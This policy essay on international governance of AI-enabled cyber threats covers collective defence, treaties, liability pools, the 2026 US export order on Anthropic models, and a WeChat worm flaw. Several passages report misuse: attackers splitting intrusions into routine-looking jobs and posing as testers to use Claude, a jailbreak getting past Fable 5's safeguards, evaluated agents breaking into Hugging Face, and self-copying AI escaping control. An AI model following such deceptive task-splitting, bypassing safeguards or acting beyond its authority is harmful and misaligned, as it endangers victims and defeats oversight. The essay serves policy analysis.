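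The letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks governments to coordinate defence locally, nationally and internationally. It calls on them to share usable threat intelligence, fund essential services that lack money or staff, and give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities defensive AI and people to help them use it. It also asks governments to "impose costs on attackers". It asks developers to offer responsible access to their models, significant funding, training and hands-on support. They should also test systems with permission, report flaws privately and make AI agents traceable to whoever is accountable for them.

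The signatories set no deadlines and pledge no money. They suggest measuring progress by how many organisations have protection, how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work, but give no targets, so nobody could show that a signatory had fallen short. John Strand, who owns the firm Black Hills Information Security, told CPO Magazine that only the call to exchange signs of intrusion more openly had "some teeth". He wanted the companies, many of which earn billions from the security community, to go much further.

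Hirshleifer's work on free riding predicts this weakness, since each signatory gains if another pays to secure a program they all use. Some signatories have paid on their own. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations to open-source groups. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Donations make up about 3% of the combined total. Credits can help maintainers write patches, but they do not pay a hospital's technicians to install those patches.

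### What middle powers could gain

Middle powers are countries such as Britain, France, Japan and Canada, which have money and expertise but cannot match the United States or China in AI. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), a June article from the British think tank Chatham House, draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that these countries are stronger when they work together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published in October, adds that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that no middle power can equal American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that as a group they can keep a meaningful choice over technology.

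Allied states could divide the work of testing models, with one institute testing for hacking skills while another tests in its own language. They could also bargain jointly. According to Zelikow and colleagues, the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the supply of AI hardware outside China. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) recommend finding such chokepoints, because a country that supplies something essential is harder to cut off.

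Skill in testing AI may also give countries leverage. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reports that Britain was at first among the few countries whose officials could evaluate Mythos. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a roughly $10 million call for proposals, suggests that middle powers could act as independent evaluators and neutral verifiers of agreements between others.

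These assets are unevenly spread. The Netherlands could use its position in the chip industry to keep its own access to frontier models, but it has less reason to use that influence on Portugal's behalf. A group of middle powers would need to agree that members with leverage will use it for everyone, in return for something such as shared funding or staff.

Zelikow and colleagues propose organising cooperation into three overlapping circles. The smallest would start with the British and American institutes and do the most dangerous work. Its scientists would build and test models for their capacity to do terrible harm, to recognise an enemy's efforts and prepare countermeasures. The circle would admit new countries for what they can contribute, and Five Eyes membership would not qualify a country automatically. It would leave regulation to national authorities so that companies could share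 secrets with it more freely.

A larger circle, modelled on nuclear suppliers' groups, would consist of countries that produce AI and its hardware. They could share the benefits of safe AI with states that accept safeguards on their own AI work, and enforce the bargain by controlling hardware exports. Zelikow and colleagues consider this worth studying but do not endorse it. The widest circle would share scientific findings and safety guidance with everyone, including China.

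Parts of this design exist. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 is the sort of work the smallest circle would do. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration under the Pax Silica initiative, which creates five working groups to protect AI supply chains and critical infrastructure. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. No single agreement joins the circles, so a warning from the smallest one is not guaranteed to reach the rest of the world.

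### Dependence on one government

A European hospital that relies on an American model for its defence depends on US political decisions for access. Less than two weeks after Anthropic widened Glasswing, a US order temporarily cut off foreign access to the company's most capable models. Stanciuc describes European frustration before the July NATO summit in Ankara, where Washington's control over access was a concern but barely featured on the official agenda. ENISA, the first EU body to gain access, had received it only at the start of June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

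Supporters of collective defence can reply that a cut-off does less harm than it seems. Patches that members have already installed keep working, and open-weight models catch up in hacking skills within several months. But that delay still matters, because the Five Eyes agencies measure the time left to prepare in months.

How much dependence harms an ally varies with what Winter-Levy and colleagues call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, an ally who loses access can switch to another model, although attackers can use it too. If the gap is large and progress is fast, they expect the United States to have both the incentive and the capacity to restrict its best systems, and allies would then lose access when it was most valuable.

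Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over large projects like Glasswing. That could make the choice of members fairer, but American export law would still apply to an American company's model. Other countries would depend less on the United States only if they had an alternative supplier or leverage over it. A country that exerts leverage by blocking exports of chipmaking equipment also hurts its own manufacturers.

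### States outside the club

A group of allied states and companies can choose its members, but attacks may still begin or land outside it. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a list of 14 countries that a source gave the Financial Times after the June expansion. All are friendly to the United States, and none is in Africa or Latin America. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* accepts that like-minded coalitions help set norms, but argues they will have limited effect while the main AI cyber powers refuse meaningful constraints.

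Outsiders still gain a good deal when members repair software. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a program that billions of devices use to secure their connections. The flaw would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The patch protects a customer in Peru as well as one in France, if somebody installs it. Members can also repair their own systems without the cooperation of an attacker's home state. Outsiders, however, may learn of a flaw only when attackers do, from the published patch, and nobody is obliged to send technicians to their hospitals.

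Other harms depend more on what happens outside the club. A contagious agent can spread from a country that receives no warnings and has no spare laboratory staff. Allies can offer that country tests and medicine, but they cannot order it to report an outbreak. An AI system that copies itself abroad poses a similar problem. A club that included the United States could reach most of the world's largest AI supercomputers, but one copy would need only a small fraction of that capacity, and some of the remaining supercomputers are in China. Zelikow and colleagues would welcome China into wider scientific discussions and, if it created an AI safety institute, into a broader suppliers' group. Neither arrangement, as they describe it, would commit China to warn others of an escaped system or to switch off a copy on its territory.

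## The case for global rules that include rivals

Supporters of global rules start from the fact that a club of allies cannot make China switch off an escaped AI system, nor can China make the United States do so. They regard protection against the worst harms as a weakest-link good, which means that an agreement that excludes one capable state leaves every other state exposed. Chesterman (2021), a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, argued that harmful AI systems would not stay within one jurisdiction, so states would need to act together.

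A state that restrains its own developers gives up its lead but removes only the risk that those developers create. Suppose that each developer who races ahead has an independent 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe. If two developers race, the chance of catastrophe is 19%, and if one of them stops, it falls to 10%. If five race, the chance is 41%, and if one stops, it falls only to 34%.

For the same reason, a state may hold back only if it expects its rivals to. Suppose two states each value the possible outcomes like this:

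- both hold back: 10;
- it races while the other holds back: 8;
- both race: 4;
- it holds back while the other races: 0.

If p is the probability that the other state holds back, then holding back is worth 10p on average. Racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4p + 4, so holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds. A purely selfish state would therefore accept limits if it were fairly sure its rival would hold back, but no national measure can provide that assurance. If racing alone is worth 12 instead of 8, racing is better however much the state trusts its rival. An agreement would then also have to make cheating less rewarding, through inspections and penalties.

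The argument is strongest for an uncontrolled AI system or a contagious weapon, where one failure anywhere could harm everyone. It is weaker for an ordinary cyberattack, which usually damages a limited number of victims. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems, which made the danger of an uncontrolled AI system less hypothetical. The United Nations (UN) Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief about the breach, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). In a statement on the brief, the panel says a local failure could spread across national boundaries and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it says that stopping this incident is no assurance that people can control more capable agents.

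### Evidence and talks at the United Nations

The UN's arrangements require the least of governments. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They publish yearly reports and shorter briefs without UN review, and they do not tell governments what to do. The panel can assess published evidence but has no power to inspect laboratories, and military AI is outside its remit.

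The main rivals disagreed even over this modest body. According to the United Nations, the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Newsday reported that China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate".

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart of the panel and is open to every state. The first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging, none of which limits what anyone may build: AI holds promise if countries weigh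 its risks and develop their own capacity; wide gaps in computing power and skills persist; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder task because they must also lead governments to "common understandings" on priorities before a UN review in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that governments still disagree about what form AI governance should take.

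### A convention with large exclusions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada and Japan, but not China. They promise to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law whenever public authorities, or companies acting for them, use AI. They must assess risks and give people a way to challenge decisions. A conference of the parties oversees the treaty. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

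The exclusions matter more for transnational harm. The treaty does not cover national security or defence. It also excludes research on unreleased systems, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government can choose how to address the risks from companies that are not acting for a government. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a private company that was still testing them, so they came from the area where the treaty is weakest.

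### Red lines

In September 2025 Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate who now co-chairs the UN panel, announced a call for red lines on AI. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. According to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*, they asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026 and wanted an independent body to enforce them.

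The signatories did not settle what to ban. Their suggestions include AI that copies itself without permission, helps design biological weapons or controls nuclear weapons. Some of the bans would apply to what people do with AI and others to what a system does, which affects how they can be enforced. A tester can check before release whether a model copies itself when given the chance, but compliance with a ban on using AI for mass surveillance depends on how a government behaves after release.

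A short list of prohibitions could suit rivals, because they would not have to agree on the rest of AI policy. But within days of the call, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts at centralised international control of AI. With less than a month until the deadline, governments have not agreed on a general list.

### An international agency

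Chesterman's 2021 article imagined an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that would coordinate states and enforce red lines. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), which Chesterman wrote with the computer scientist Wendy Hall, proposes a milder version. This agency would maintain evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, train regulators, and give governments a trusted place to share information about frontier risks, but it would not license every model. Chesterman and Hall were both involved in the UN's AI advisory body.

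Other supporters want an agency with more of the IAEA's powers. It would set safety and security standards for frontier developers, inspect their laboratories and data centres, track advanced chips and publicly report serious violations. States would then decide how to respond, if necessary through the UN. An agreement on chips could help enforce these rules. Under a plan by the researcher Haydn Belfield, only countries that accept oversight of large training runs could buy the most advanced chips. That would reward compliance as long as the members controlled the supply, but China is building its own chip industry partly to escape such pressure.

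China proposed a new institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2025. The international law blog Völkerrechtsblog calls China the first major power to make a formal proposal of this kind. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which Chinese institutions led with a co-leader from the University of Cambridge, would put the UN at the centre of the system. China's support shows that a rival may want to join a new organisation, but not whether it would admit inspectors to its data centres.

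### A halt to the most advanced development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if developers built it with today's methods, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop development towards superintelligence until it could proceed safely. People could keep using existing AI.

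The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and puts runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under monitoring. A developer could still train a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations, under monitoring. Members would also have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and place it in a monitored facility. Smaller clusters could not break the limit quickly, because even 16 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to reach it.

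A limit on computing alone would weaken as methods improve. By one estimate, better training and better use of finished models together let the same amount of computing achieve about ten times as much each year. At that rate, a developer two years from now could do with 10²⁴ operations what takes 10²⁶ today. MIRI therefore also wants to ban research that makes AI more powerful or helps developers evade monitoring. This would demand much more of governments, which would have to supervise what scientists work on as well as where chips are.

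MIRI thinks its draft agreement would have been technically sufficient when published, but acknowledges that the political will does not exist. No government has adopted the agreement.

### Joint control backed by threats

An even more demanding proposal builds on MAIM, the doctrine of deterring dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Members would place most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure facilities under a new international organisation, which would develop advanced AI there. The organisation would at first make decisions as the European Coal and Steel Community did, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a common authority in the 1950s.

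The organisation could stop a dangerous project by cutting off its access to computing power. Individual states could also stop one by using shared off-switches or, in extreme cases, by intervening alone. This double control is meant to prevent the organisation, or whoever captured it, from using the machines to dominate everyone else. European countries could start the organisation with any willing partners and announce in advance which foreign projects they would act against.

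Joint control would address the fear behind the race, since no state would own the most powerful system. But it would require the United States and China to hand over their most valuable machines, the largest sacrifice in any of these proposals. Rivals might also doubt or misread the threats, an objection Mazarr also raised to MAIM.

| Proposal | Members | Main duties | Powers | Status in December 2026 |
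|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; every UN member can join the talks | None | Publish evidence, hold meetings | Both operating |
| Council of Europe convention | Mainly European states and their partners | Protect rights, assess risks | Review by the parties | Open for signature |
| Red lines | All states | Ban agreed uses and behaviours | Not yet defined | Open letter |
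| AI agency | Willing states first, more later | From sharing information to accepting inspection | From setting standards to reporting violations | Several proposals, including one from China |
| Halt to advanced development | Coalition led by the United States and China | Limit training and research, register chips | Monitoring of chips and research | Draft by a nonprofit |
| Joint control of computing | Willing states first, then all | Place frontier chips in shared facilities | Shutdown by the organisation or by members | Outline |

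### What international law already requires

A state already has a duty not to knowingly allow people to use its territory to harm other states. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters badly damaged two British warships. The court did so because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. The duty can also apply to a private company's activities. In the earlier Trail Smelter arbitration, Canada had to pay for damage that fumes from a Canadian smelter caused to farmland in Washington State.

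Lawyers call the standard in such cases due diligence. A state must take reasonable steps, given what it knew or should have known and the means it had. If it does and harm still happens, it has not broken the law. For AI, reasonable steps might include requiring developers to test dangerous models, and ordering a company to shut down a system that is attacking computers abroad.

How far this duty extends to AI is unsettled. According to an article in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow AI agents to be developed or deployed on their territory. *Handle with Care* (Coco and Dias, 2023) discusses due diligence as a way to manage the risks of AI. *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* (Ridings, 2026) reports that scholars used to treat due diligence as an obligation in itself, but many now see it as a standard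 for judging whether a state has met some other obligation, such as preventing genocide. On the second view, a country harmed by foreign AI must first identify another obligation that covers the harm.

One candidate for a global rule is the duty to prevent and redress harm across borders. In a Yale Law Journal note, Walton proposed applying this duty to cyberattacks too small to count as a use of force. The approach suits AI because the victim would only have to show that a foreign government failed in its duty to prevent or repair the damage, not that it ordered the attack.

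Beatrice Walton returned to AI with Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, published in September, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that technology leaders' warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Such public warnings could also matter under existing law, because they make it harder for a developer's government to say that it could not have foreseen the danger.

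A victim would still have serious trouble proving its case. Suppose a criminal in one country uses a model from a second, running on a rented server in a third, to disable a hospital in a fourth. The hospital's government must establish who the criminal was, which model the criminal used, and what each of the other governments knew. Foreign companies hold the most useful records. If the criminal ran an open-weight model on a private machine, the developer may have no record of it.

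Even full records may not explain why a system acted as it did. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, points out that machine-learning models often work through complex internal processes, which makes it harder to determine what caused the harm. If an agent broke into a network that nobody had told it to attack, the victim's lawyers would have to show that better oversight would have prevented the break-in.

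In the Corfu Channel case, the court allowed Britain, the victim, to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania alone controlled the place where the evidence was. A victim of AI could make the same argument about logs in a foreign data centre. But the court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and Albania did not settle Britain's claim until the 1990s. Due diligence gives governments a reason to supervise their developers and gives victims a basis for a claim, but it cannot stop an attack that takes only hours.

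### Paying victims from a common fund

A common fund could spare victims much of the argument about fault. Tran looks for models in vaccine compensation, financial regulation, environmental law and civil nuclear energy. The nuclear system is especially well developed. Under the nuclear liability conventions, the operator of a power station pays for an accident whether or not it was careless, and victims claim only from the operator, not from its suppliers. The operator must carry insurance up to a set amount, and in some arrangements public or international funds pay for part of the remaining damage.

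In the United States, if a serious nuclear accident exhausts the operator's own insurance, the owners of all the other large reactors also contribute to a shared pool. They owe up to roughly $160 million for each of their reactors, and with more than 90 reactors the pool can raise about $15 billion.

An AI version might make a developer liable without proof of fault, require it to buy insurance, and collect more money from other developers after a disaster. Tran proposes no specific design and sees several difficulties. Compensation for injuries varies greatly between countries, and poorer countries may have weak insurance markets. Governments would also have to justify using public money to insure a private technology whose public benefit, unlike that of vaccination, may be unclear.

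The small number of frontier developers is another problem. If ten companies each promised $1 billion, the pool would hold $10 billion, and one flaw in a widely used method could lead to claims against several of them at once. A nuclear accident also has an obvious location, whereas with AI somebody must show which system was involved, unless the fund pays for any large attack of a certain kind.

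A fund like this compensates people after they have been harmed. It could also prevent some harm indirectly, since an insurer that must pay for accidents has reason to inspect developers' precautions and charge careless companies more. It also seems easier to negotiate than a halt, because rivals could contribute without revealing how their models work.

### Capture, unfairness and delay

Powerful governments or companies might take control of a global body. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, discusses this risk to the UN panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Scientists need freedom from political influence, but governments will use their findings only if the scientists understand political realities. Oweke warns that institutions lose authority when they fail to keep this balance.

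Supporters of the panel can point to its rules, under which members serve as individuals and the UN cannot rewrite their conclusions. Chesterman and Hall want companies to take part without controlling the process, and note that private companies now develop the technology with minimal public oversight. These are good arguments for an agency that collects evidence, but they are less convincing for an organisation that could shut down data centres or owned most of the world's frontier chips, because control of it would be worth far more.

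A second worry is that limits would preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when they take effect. Countries without frontier models would then depend permanently on the United States and China. Chesterman and Hall reply that global rules should also share AI's benefits and build up poorer countries' ability to regulate. They note that the UN gives every country a seat, which no club of powerful states does. Their proposal depends on money that rich countries have not committed. How much a limit protects the leaders also depends on its design. A licence that only the richest companies can obtain protects them, whereas a ceiling on training constrains them most and lets others catch up to it. But under MIRI's draft, the leaders would keep the models they already have that exceed the ceiling.

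Delay may be the most serious objection. The Council of Europe's treaty took about five years from the first study to the signing, while AI companies now release much stronger models every few months. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN panel recognises that governments need evidence to act well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

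Chesterman and Hall answer that an agency need not begin with a universal treaty. Middle powers such as Britain, India, Japan and Switzerland could start it with willing companies and scientific institutions, using the existing network of AI testing institutes, and admit others later. Some supporters of stricter limits add that having a draft text ready is worthwhile because a crisis could suddenly make governments willing to act.

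Starting small would save time, but it gives up the main advantage of global rules until the rivals join. An agency without the United States and China would share warnings and standards much as a club of allies does. Chesterman and Hall accept that both countries are indispensable in the long run. They see the central conflict as between governments and private companies, with the one between East and West secondary. If they are right, Washington and Beijing share an interest in gaining control over their own developers, but each may still want its developers to beat the other's.

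### Where the three views part

An international treaty on AI harms adds little if the developer's government or the victim's defences usually stop an attack before it spreads. Existing counts do not settle whether they do. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, the European Union's cybersecurity agency recorded 11,079 incidents between July 2023 and June 2024, of which 322, or about 3%, affected several member states. This suggests that most attacks have a limited reach, but the count covers cyber incidents of every kind, and the 322 exclude attacks from abroad on a single country.

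International health rules oblige governments to report outbreaks even when a report will hurt their trade, and nuclear treaties oblige them to accept inspectors. A similar agreement on AI is more plausible if governments have mostly complied with these rules when doing so was against their interests. If they have hidden outbreaks and weapons programmes without much penalty, resilience at home and arrangements with trusted allies look like the better choice.

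The case for including rivals also depends on whether outsiders can check compliance with limits on AI, for example by tracking chips. In the two-state example, each government needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the other is holding back. Inspections that reliably catch secret training runs could provide that confidence. If developers can hide such runs, or no longer need large data centres for dangerous work, a treaty could restrain only the honest side.

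Rivals must also be willing to sign. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but promising to warn each other is a much smaller concession than accepting limits on what either may build. If they agree only to warnings, other countries will learn of some dangers sooner but will still have to defend themselves against AI systems that neither power has agreed to restrain.

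## Have national measures contained AI harms so far?

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that attackers were using its model Claude to break into organisations abroad. Its report two months later, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributed the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The case is a good first test of whether one country can contain an AI harm, because an American company ran the model, a foreign state backed the attackers, and the targets were in several countries.

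### An espionage campaign run largely by a model

The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins but did not name the countries.

The attackers' software divided each break-in into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked routine by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and explore the network behind it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Claude also sometimes invented results, such as passwords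 that did not work, so the attackers had to check its work.

The sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's monitoring. Over the next ten days the company traced the operation, banned Claude accounts as it found them, and informed victims and the authorities. Banning the accounts could not remove the attackers from networks they had already entered, and Anthropic saw signs that the group had handed its access to other teams.

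No government could have done all of this alone. The United States could have ordered Anthropic to watch for misuse, which the company was already doing, but it could hardly arrest people working for another state. China's government presumably could have stopped the group, but by Anthropic's account it was the sponsor. The victims' governments could only have made break-ins harder. Such defences may have helped, since the attackers relied mostly on standard hacking tools and most targets seem to have escaped. Anthropic does not explain why those targets escaped.

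Monitoring in one country therefore limited a harm in several others, but only because the attackers had chosen a closed model. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company would have seen their requests or been able to close their accounts. Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, so the group may have moved to another model without Anthropic knowing.

### The American order of June 2026

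Seven months after that report, the US government tried a much stronger measure. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted members of Project Glasswing. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either version to any foreign national, anywhere in the world.

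The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because American export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

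The US restriction was the first export control on specific AI models, as Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets his department tell a single company that it needs a licence without writing a general rule. He relied on provisions about foreign military intelligence that apply to particular countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found no precedent for using them against every foreign person regardless of country.

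Reuters and Bloomberg reporters each saw a copy of the letter. Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be right if Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence for it. Anthropic complained the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received no specific details.

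The evidence turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the findings convinced officials that jailbreaks unlocking the model's more dangerous skills would soon follow.

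Allies got no exemption. The British prime minister's office asked for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union also took its case to the White House, since the decision was no longer Anthropic's. The Next Web lists ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the bodies that lost access. But Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that in early June, after Anthropic made its offer, an ENISA official said the agency did not yet have active access. ENISA probably lost a tool it had been promised but had not yet begun to use.

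Some early members of Glasswing, including the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American organisations. OpenAI said the same day that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign defenders waited longer for Mythos 5, which ENISA received only in September, according to Bertuzzi's *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

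### Did the order protect anyone?

Two days after the order, 54 security professionals asked the government to lift it. They argued that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing rapidly, and that other models could already find insecure code just as well. Poireault (2026) reports in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* that the signatories included Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief.

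Anthropic's tests support the claim about other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, but anybody with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

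Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, adds that GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover, had completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded more often, but an attacker can try many times. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

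The claim that defenders lost more than attackers is harder to establish, and nobody has measured the difference. If other models were as good as Fable 5, defenders could have switched to them as easily as attackers could. The claim is more convincing for Mythos 5, because only vetted defenders were given access to it, though those who kept Mythos Preview lost less. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that security companies were frustrated and that the halt would cut short their early experiments.

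The order did bring one improvement. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic could have made this fix with the model still running, though a shutdown was a strong reason to hurry.

The government had a useful power but used it on weak evidence. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. If somebody had found one, a shutdown would have been easier to defend, because Fable 5 would have offered the public much of what Anthropic had reserved for trusted defenders, and 18 days offline might have been a small loss by comparison.

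The legal footing was also weak. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to, according to S&P Global. In a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from the office of Rep. Liccardo, members of Congress asked for the factual basis of the supposed military intelligence risk. A customer with employees in Canada sued. In a LinkedIn post reported by CyberScoop, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, called the decision "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" and noted that the same bureau was allowing sales of advanced chips to China.

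The episode showed mixed results for denial at the border. A single government made a closed model unavailable worldwide in an evening, which no treaty body could have done. But it could not cut off foreigners without also cutting off Americans, and it had no comparable control over a Chinese model with similar capabilities.

### How long source control can hold

Restricting a model protects people only until attackers can get something equally capable. That happens when another company sells a comparable model, someone publishes one with open weights, or an outsider gains access to the restricted model itself, whichever comes first.

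The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months in hacking, which would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Kimi K3's poor performance suggests that matching Mythos Preview may take longer.

The other two routes were quicker. GPT-5.5, which could sometimes complete the same simulated attack, was on general sale by 12 June, about two months after the Mythos announcement. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They could use the model but had no copy of its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access once it identified them.

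Several months could be enough for defenders who work quickly, but repairs have been slow. Almost five months into Glasswing, the records Garrity checked listed fixes for less than 2% of the suspected flaws. Many of those flaws may be harmless or not real, and companies do not always publish their repairs. Even so, at that pace most of the work would remain when the 4 to 7 months ended. A government that restricts a model without also paying for repairs gains little from the delay.

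Widely available models also help defenders, whichever country the models come from. Researchers at the American startup DepthFirst modified GLM, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and used it to search open-source software that TikTok relies on. They found a chain of flaws that let them reach a phone's camera and photos while its owner browsed TikTok. TikTok fixed the flaws before DepthFirst published its findings, and had no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers (*AI found TikTok flaw that could expose a phone’s camera*, 2026).

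### A flaw in a Chinese app, found in California

A more serious flaw also came to light in September 2026, in WeChat, the Chinese app for messages, calls and payments. Semafor's *US firm alerts WeChat to AI hacking tool* (2026) reported that an American startup had found the potentially devastating flaw. The startup, Calif, gives its own account in *WeWorm* (2026).

The flaw was in the part of WeChat that handles internet calls. An attacker could call somebody on their contact list and take over that person's account while the phone was still ringing. The hijacked account could then call the victim's contacts in the same way, which makes the attack a worm, a program that spreads by itself. Calif demonstrated this with three phones, and nobody has reported a real attack.

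WeChat and its Chinese version had 1.439 billion monthly users in June. If each hijacked account took over one more every ten minutes, a worm that began with one account would reach them all after 31 doublings, or just over five hours. A real worm would be slower, because people decline calls, switch their phones off and share many of the same contacts. Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief data scientist at the US National Security Agency, still thought it could reach hundreds of millions of devices within hours, according to The Next Web's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm*. Governments could not negotiate with one another in that time, and few could even issue a useful warning.

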